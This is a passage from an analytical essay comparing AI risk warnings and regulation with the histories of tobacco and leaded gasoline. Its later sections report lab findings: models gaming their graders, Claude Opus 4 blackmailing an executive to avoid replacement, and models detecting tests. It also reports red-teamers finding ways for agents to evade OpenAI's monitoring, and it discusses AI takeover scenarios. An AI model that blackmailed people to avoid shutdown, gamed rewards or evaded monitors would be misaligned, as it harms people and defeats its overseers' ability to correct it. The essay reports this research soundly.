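In October 2024 the authors added a note to the essay saying that several of them had other affiliations and that all were expressing personal views. The note did not name the companies, which readers needed to know. In July 2025 an enlarged group published a longer version that named them and listed further ties, including part-time work for Meta and consulting for the chipmaker Nvidia.

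The critics were therefore right about the disclosure, and the authors eventually corrected most of the problem. But the ties do not explain the essay's content well. Its authors asked for transparency rules that would apply to some of their own companies, and several other authors were well known for criticizing the industry. The two camps were also in contact. Casper and colleagues thank two of the essay's authors, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussions.

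### The case against acting on guesses

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a deeper objection in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. In a claim quoted by Casper and colleagues, they say it is "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that equals people at almost all mental tasks). Narayanan and Kapoor write that there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions".

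Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a tested theory to work from, so an estimate of 10% may be little more than a feeling. By contrast, an insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash because millions of people have driven cars, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such figures to justify drastic rules. The rule for weighing false alarms against missed dangers supports a ban that could prevent harm a million times its own cost whenever the probability of that harm is above about one in a million. Nobody can tell by intuition whether the true probability is one in a million or one in a billion. Someone could therefore justify banning almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster.

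The objection is much weaker against cheap measures, such as incident reporting, that would be worthwhile over a wide range of probabilities. It also does not show that the danger is small, because someone who believes that nobody can estimate the probability has no basis for calling it negligible.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, extend the sceptical position. They expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations can change. They therefore put more emphasis on reforming institutions and helping society withstand harm. If they are right, governments will have more time to learn from early problems, and waiting will do less harm. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, in which case governments would be least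 certain to have that extra time.

### What both sides now support

The longer version of the 2024 essay brought the two sides much closer. It acknowledged that tobacco companies had used inconclusive studies to prevent regulation, and that people had sometimes used evidence-based policy as an excuse for inaction. It cited Casper and colleagues and argued that policymakers should speed up the production of evidence instead of waiting for it.

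They recommended testing models before release, making large companies disclose more about safety, and monitoring harm after release. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who often have to get around a model's safeguards to find out whether someone could misuse it. Doing so may break the company's terms of service and expose them to a ban or a lawsuit. Most of these measures resemble items on Casper and colleagues' list.

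Both groups also see value in deciding in advance what evidence should trigger action. The 2024 essay proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible developments with responses. *Transformer* noted that this resembled the "if-then commitments" that some AI safety researchers had already proposed. For example, if a model can help an amateur as much as a weapons expert could, its developer must make sure that a determined attacker cannot get that help. People who disagree about when such a model will exist can still agree on what to do if it does. *Transformer* argued for putting the legal framework in place early, because a legislature that starts only after a model has this capability might need another two years.

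They still disagree about limits on building or selling models when the evidence is incomplete, and about using a model's training cost, or the amount of computing it took, to decide which developers a law covers. Casper and colleagues accept these two measures as imperfect substitutes until governments can evaluate models themselves. The longer essay warns against relying too heavily on such measures.

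### California's second attempt

The same month as the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics to advise California on regulating advanced AI. They published their findings in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Several people who wrote the 2024 essay also worked on the report.

They counted simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm. They argued that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. This is true, but physicists can make that prediction from a well-tested theory, and Narayanan and Kapoor say AI has no such theory. The example shows that people can know about a danger before it happens, but it doesn't show that they already know about a danger from AI.

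Some of the missing evidence had also begun to appear. Since the veto, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that they were needed. Researchers had found that models could often tell when someone was testing them, so the tests might underestimate danger.

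Bommasani, Singer and colleagues conclude from the history of tobacco that companies should not be able to keep their knowledge of risks private. The first American cigarette label carried one weak line of warning, although the manufacturers knew much more about the dangers. The industry also fought stronger labels, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota, and weaker federal rules overrode state efforts. Bommasani and colleagues say stronger labels would have reduced smoking more, which is plausible but hard to prove.

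They add that disclosure is not enough, because a company can distort public understanding even when the facts are available, so they want outsiders to check companies' claims. They say they are not accusing AI companies of having the tobacco companies' motives, and note that many AI developers have called for transparency and published safety plans.

### Do the state laws produce evidence?

Three states have since passed disclosure laws for the largest developers. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describe their main requirements:

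| Law | In force from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar rules, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws will produce some evidence, but its quality will vary. A safety framework describes what a company plans to do. Outsiders can compare that plan with what the company later does, but the plan does not show how dangerous a model is.

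Incident reports are more informative, especially about sudden failures. If a similar law had covered leaded gasoline in 1924, officials would have learned quickly of the poisonings at Bayway. They would have learned little about the lead building up in children, because there was no single event for a company to report. AI could also do gradual harm, for example by weakening people's skills or judgment, and incident reports would probably miss that harm.

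Whistleblower protection can help expose information that a company wants to hide, but only if an employee risks speaking out. Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" in 1962, but he did so in an internal report.

Illinois's audits come closest to the independent check that lead research lacked for forty years. Their value will depend on who chooses the auditors, what the auditors can see and how much they may publish. Enforcement also matters, and New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. The companies covered all take in more than $500 million a year, so that fine is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

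### Who gives regulators evidence

Federal agencies usually invite public comments before they write a rule. If AI companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, their comments should cite unusually many sources. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by ten federal agencies.

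They collected 13,698 comments, then removed very short ones and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. A language model picked out the sources each comment cited. Roughly one in five of the citations it extracted did not match those that people had marked by hand, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. The researchers then adjusted for the length of the comments and for differences between organizations and topics. Their results imply these numbers:

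| Who commented | Sources cited in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times as many |
| Businesses | 4.0 | – |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | About the same |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times as many |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 times as many |
| Universities | 9.6 | About 8 times as many |

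Businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone provide little evidence that companies control regulators by supplying most of the information.

Tran and colleagues also found that more than half of commenters cited their own organizations' work at least once, but 38 commenters, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies, accounted for 55% of all such citations. About 16% of the research articles that businesses cited were their own, compared with 40% for universities. This contradicts the paper's statement that businesses refer to their own research most often. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it had not yet been through peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

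The researchers see a contradiction between companies' calls for evidence-based policy and how little evidence they cite, and suggest that the calls may be a delaying tactic. The data cannot show whether they are. A company may describe its own experience without citing anything, and the "business" group includes many firms that do not develop AI and may never have called for more evidence. Counting sources also does not measure their quality or whether regulators used them. Nor did the study measure other ways companies can influence policy, including lobbying and political spending.

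### Testing the comparison with tobacco

Casper and colleagues ask their readers to guess which of three unlabeled quotations is about AI. One is what a doctor told Congress about tobacco in 1965, another is what Lofgren and her colleagues wrote about SB 1047, and the third comes from a 1990 paper against acting on climate change. The quotations sound alike, but the resemblance is weak evidence about anyone's motives, because an honest scientist in 1950 could also have said that the evidence on smoking was incomplete.

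The strongest evidence against the tobacco companies came from internal documents that contradicted their public statements. Casper and colleagues cite nothing comparable about the people who asked for more evidence on AI. Without such documents, the best evidence of whether those people were sincere is what they have done since.

The 2024 essay does fairly well. It supported disclosure in the meantime, and later work by the same researchers proposed specific ways to produce evidence. Its weakest point is that it never defined its "high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues also complained that its research goals were too vague to tell when they had been met. The first goal was a classification of AI risks, and a public database of such risks already existed.

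Casado does worse, because in his 2024 essay he did not say how much marginal risk would justify a new law and offered no interim measures beyond existing rules. His position resembles Kehoe's promise to stop selling leaded gasoline if anyone showed an "actual hazard". But Casado was open about his interest, while cigarette companies had hidden behind a research committee that they presented as independent. He told Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, that as an investor he clearly had a bias, and that he should be "a voice" in the debate but not lead it.

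AI companies have a mixed record on disclosing risks. Microsoft did not disclose the causes of Bing Chat's behavior, while OpenAI and Anthropic have published test results that made their products look more dangerous, and some company leaders warn about AI's risks. Audits and whistleblowers could provide a better test by showing whether a company's internal assessments match what it tells the public.

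People who asked for evidence can also be judged by how they respond to new evidence. In 2024 Lofgren could fairly say that there was little scientific evidence of models helping to create weapons. Anyone who still says this should explain why the companies' later test results are insufficient and what results would be sufficient.

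## How AI risk warnings differ from warnings about lead and tobacco

No cigarette company president of the 1950s told the public that cigarettes might kill millions of people, but the heads of three leading AI companies have given an even graver warning about their own product. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have since continued to build more capable models.

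### Warnings from the people who sell the product

People usually trust an admission that hurts the person making it, and by that standard the 2023 statement is better evidence of danger than anything cigarette makers told the public. It also came early, whereas smokers learned what company chemists thought only decades later, through leaks and lawsuits.

A reputation for danger does not hurt an AI company the way it hurt a cigarette company. The risk of cancer gave people no reason to buy cigarettes, but a model that could threaten humanity would have to be extremely capable, and customers and investors pay for capability. Hiscott describes a cynical reading in which AI leaders exaggerate the danger to present themselves as the only people who can handle it. Regulators might then rely on them for guidance, which would give the industry more control over its own oversight.

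That explanation fits some signers better than others. Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google and Yoshua Bengio was a professor in Montreal, so neither was selling an AI model.

Company leaders could sincerely believe their warnings about AI and still continue to build it, because each may think that a less careful rival would build it anyway. But every competitor can make the same excuse. If they all believe it, none will stop alone, which is an argument for rules that bind all of them at once.

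Companies that sell AI are among those warning about its risks, which strengthens the case for telling the public early, though less than a costly admission would.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit the companies they are meant to control. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

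Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) replied more fully a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53, the California disclosure law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption, and that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic customers.

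SB 53's exemption for smaller companies is a good answer to the concern that regulation shuts out small rivals. Rules do this mainly through fixed costs. Suppose, for illustration, that complying costs $5 million a year. That would take half the revenue of a startup with sales of $10 million, but only 0.07% of the $7 billion a year that Anthropic was then earning. Under SB 53 the startup would pay nothing, and the smallest company covered would pay 1% of its revenue. The law's costs therefore fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors.

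This does not clear Anthropic's lobbying in general of suspicion of self-interest. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. A company trying to burden its rivals with regulation would probably not propose such a bill, but a company that wanted manageable rules for itself might.

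Sacks's charge also doesn't settle whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a true warning, as smoke detector makers do.

### What the companies want from Congress

The industry's political money is divided. Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought each other in 2026. If the industry's warnings were a joint scheme to obtain strict rules, its money should instead support such rules. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) covers most of the table's contents. The details of Anthropic's gift come from WYSU (2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

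| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no federal freeze on state laws without an adequate replacement |
| Major donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of a16z, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic, $20 million to a related nonprofit, which may not spend it on elections |
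| Spending on Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI law who ran for Congress | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Bores lost the primary to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and similar groups, and compares this with the political spending of oil and drug companies. Because the total combines money for and against stricter rules, it indicates how much the industry cares about regulation but doesn't show which rules it wants.

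The spending achieved less than its donors hoped. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent the most in such a race on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who then lost despite its $4.8 million in support. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

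Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Since then the main fight has been over preemption, or whether a federal law would override state laws. CCIA, a technology trade group, says preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about how fast people will adopt AI.

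The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On November 19 one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, announced a rewrite that would let stronger state laws survive. This part of the bill matters most for early warnings because it affects the rules that make companies report what they know. Federal law also overrode stronger state efforts on cigarette labels.

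OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia also lobby directly. They spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Their reports for October to December are not due until January, so no total is available yet for their lobbying since the election.

### Doubt as a political tool

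Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, asked in a 2018 paper whether companies would come to use doubt about superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) the way tobacco companies had used doubt about cancer. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which people voice to understand a question better, from politicized scepticism, which they voice to achieve something else, though the same person can do both.

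In 2018, Baum found only hints of politically motivated scepticism about AI risk. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and only two of 45 projects trying to build general AI dismissed concerns about its risks. But he expected companies to have a strong motive to promote such scepticism once the technology became profitable and regulation threatened those profits. He also foresaw that a company might do the opposite and voice concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment.

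He gave four reasons to expect that politicized doubt would work especially well:

- Many of the experts who could settle the question work for the companies that rules would restrict.
- Computer scientists had seen earlier AI booms collapse, so many independent ones were already sceptical.
- Nobody can observe superintelligence before it exists.
- Some of the companies run the search engines and social networks where people get their information.

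The AI industry has since made profits and spent money on politics, but the money mostly supports arguments about who should regulate and how much rules would cost. This is ordinary lobbying, whereas the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's campaign disputed the science itself. Sacks did dispute the danger when he spoke of fear-mongering, but an observer can't tell from that remark alone which of Baum's categories he belongs in.

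Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right, but his reasoning implies that experts may disagree about AI for much longer than they did about smoking. A government that waits for them to agree might wait indefinitely, which strengthens the case for a warning that openly describes the disagreement.

### A forecast instead of a death count

By 1964 researchers had counted lung cancer deaths in seven cohort studies. Nobody can run such a study of an AI takeover, in which AI systems would seize control from people, because it has never happened and would leave no unexposed population for comparison.

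Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The case for expecting a takeover begins with how companies train AI. A model rewarded for high scores may earn them by gaming the grading instead of helping people, and a very capable model might score highest by taking control of the grading.

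Laboratory experiments support parts of this argument. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of the model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs.

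Like the experiment with cigarette tar on mice, these experiments show that harm can occur under artificial conditions, but not how often it would occur outside the laboratory. Lynch and colleagues deliberately left the models few ways to reach their goals other than blackmail, and knew of no model that had done this in ordinary use. The mouse experiment became convincing because studies of patients and doctors also linked smoking to cancer. There are no comparable studies for AI takeover.

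Many people therefore turn to surveys of experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Under the decision rule for warnings, a probability that high would easily justify a warning, because silence about a real risk of extinction would do far more harm than a false alarm.

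The survey answers are estimates rather than measurements, and only about 15% of the researchers invited took part. Those who did gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the date when machines could take over every occupation at 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Since the estimates differed by 69 years depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations, the respondents' estimates of extinction risk are probably not accurate to within a few percentage points.

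Other forecasters give much lower numbers. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, put it at 0.38%.

There is some reason to trust the superforecasters less on this subject. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

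The company leaders exaggerated only a little in their forecasts, which weakens the charge that they hype what AI can do. Their record also weakens any argument for waiting that assumes powerful AI is decades away. But Todd scored forecasts of progress and revenue, and someone can predict both correctly and still be wrong about whether capable models will act against people.

The AI case is weaker mainly because there are no deaths to count. A takeover is therefore less certain than the link between smoking and lung cancer was in 1954, let alone in 1964, and people who warn of one have to admit that if they are honest. Scientifically, Christiano's position is closer to Yandell Henderson's when he warned about leaded gasoline in 1925. Such warnings can turn out to be right, as Henderson's did, or wrong, as when officials expected a swine flu epidemic in 1976. Waiting for a death count would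 still be a mistake, because nobody would be in a position to act on it after a completed takeover.

### Harms that plaintiffs already allege

Some of the harm people attribute to AI doesn't involve takeover. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

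These claims are much closer to the tobacco cases, because they concern a product on sale and injuries that courts and researchers can examine. But some users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. The worldwide suicide rate is about nine per 100,000 people a year, which would mean about 90,000 deaths a year among a billion AI users. A record of a conversation can show what a chatbot told one person, but researchers would have to compare users with similar people who did not use chatbots to learn whether chatbots raise the rate.

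OpenAI has published some of the relevant data. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With so many people involved, the chatbot's replies matter a great deal. But the estimate is not evidence that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, because people already in distress may seek out a chatbot, just as Fisher suggested that early cancer might lead people to smoke.

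The state suits strengthen the case for warning users, especially parents, about today's chatbots. People can accept that warning without believing in an AI takeover. The suits are evidence of takeover risk only in that they suggest companies sell models whose behavior they cannot fully control. A campaign that mixed the two dangers could make a takeover seem as certain as a documented injury, or could make the documented injuries sound speculative.

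### What insiders know

Unlike the tobacco companies' chemists, some AI researchers have taken their concerns straight to the public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, although he considered current models low-risk.

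By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Digital Market Reports (2026) writes in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's criticism deserves particular attention because outsiders rely on those reports.

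These statements show that informed people are worried enough to give up good jobs or criticize their industry in public, but the statements are still opinions. If Coxon or Robinson disclosed a company's hidden test result showing danger, that would be much stronger evidence and closer to what the tobacco papers revealed.

On October 8, 2026, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Resignations attract attention and deprive a company of skilled people. But if everyone who cares about safety leaves, fewer of the remaining employees will recognize a danger and report it. Which choice helps more depends on whether the company listens to its safety staff and whether they can safely speak to outsiders.

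In 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed agreements never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, so they do not help an employee who finds that a model is dangerous but legal. California's new law covers reports of catastrophic risk, but its special protections are for employees who assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might have less protection.

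There is some evidence that AI companies hold back unwelcome research. WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two researchers leaving. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research. The report relied largely on unnamed sources and concerned jobs rather than catastrophic risk, so it is much weaker evidence than the record on tobacco. Hiscott mentions a different kind of selective disclosure, in which Meta reportedly submitted a specially tuned version of a model for a public ranking and released another to users.

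Casper and colleagues note that before 2020 developers usually published the code and methods behind the best AI systems, but that companies have since become more secretive. Secrecy can protect trade secrets and keep dangerous methods from spreading, but it also leaves independent researchers without what they need to check a company's claims. In this respect AI resembles lead more than tobacco, since Kehoe's laboratory dominated lead research, while any epidemiologist could find smokers to study.

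A counterexample came in October 2026, when the evaluation group METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. OpenAI had given two outside researchers deep access for three weeks to the system that monitors its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that, when they started their work, nobody was monitoring the company's reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs for its most capable models.

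A company's openness about risk can also be used against it in court. On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

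Quoting AI executives' risk warnings is fair, but it may encourage them to give fewer, just as lawsuits encouraged tobacco lawyers to keep useful research out of company files. The warnings could also help AI companies in other cases. Cigarette makers told courts that smokers had always known the risks, and an AI company could make the same argument by citing a warning its chief executive signed. Requiring companies to disclose risks would avoid part of this problem.

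The public has more access to insiders' fears about AI than it ever had to tobacco chemists' views, which strengthens the case for early warning. But AI companies still hold most of the data behind those fears. This makes any particular warning harder to check, which is a reason to demand the data as well as to warn early.

### Slow poisons and fast change

Leaded gasoline took 27 years after its first sale to reach nearly every American pump, and lung cancer develops almost as slowly. These delays hid the harm, but they also gave researchers decades to discover it and governments decades to act.

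AI is spreading much faster than lead or tobacco did. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. By Todd's count, Anthropic and OpenAI together had reached $100 billion by July 2026, although superforecasters had expected only $90 billion by the end of that year. This growth shows how quickly people can come to depend on a product whose risks are still uncertain, though revenue does not measure those risks.

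Fast change also helps researchers, because they can test each new model. But the evidence needs to arrive before the harm. With a poison that works over decades, waiting three years for a study adds only a small part of the total harm. If Christiano is right about the next three years, a three-year study of AI risk could finish after the event it was meant to predict.

His forecast will be only partly testable. Suppose that "a high risk" means 40%, that a sceptic puts the risk at 1%, and that an observer in 2026 thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right. If three years pass without a takeover, the observer should lower the chance that Christiano's estimate was right only from 50% to 38% (0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.99)). Public trust would probably suffer more, since many people would remember the warning as a false alarm. People who warn about AI therefore have good reason to give probabilities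 and say in advance what would change their minds.

Taking lead out of gasoline and quitting smoking limited further damage, though neither could reverse deaths or restore lost IQ points. Some AI products are even easier to withdraw, because a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. But a company cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work, and other people have copied them. An AI takeover would be even harder to reverse, because the AI systems would by definition have the power to stop people from correcting the mistake.

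How early to act depends on the kind of danger. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, its maker can correct it, and regulators can learn from the first injuries. The case for warning before there is proof is stronger when a danger might arrive within a few years and could not be undone, though this does not make an AI takeover any more probable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan may be right that institutions will slow AI's effects, but if a government relies on that delay and it does not happen, the government cannot recover the time it lost.
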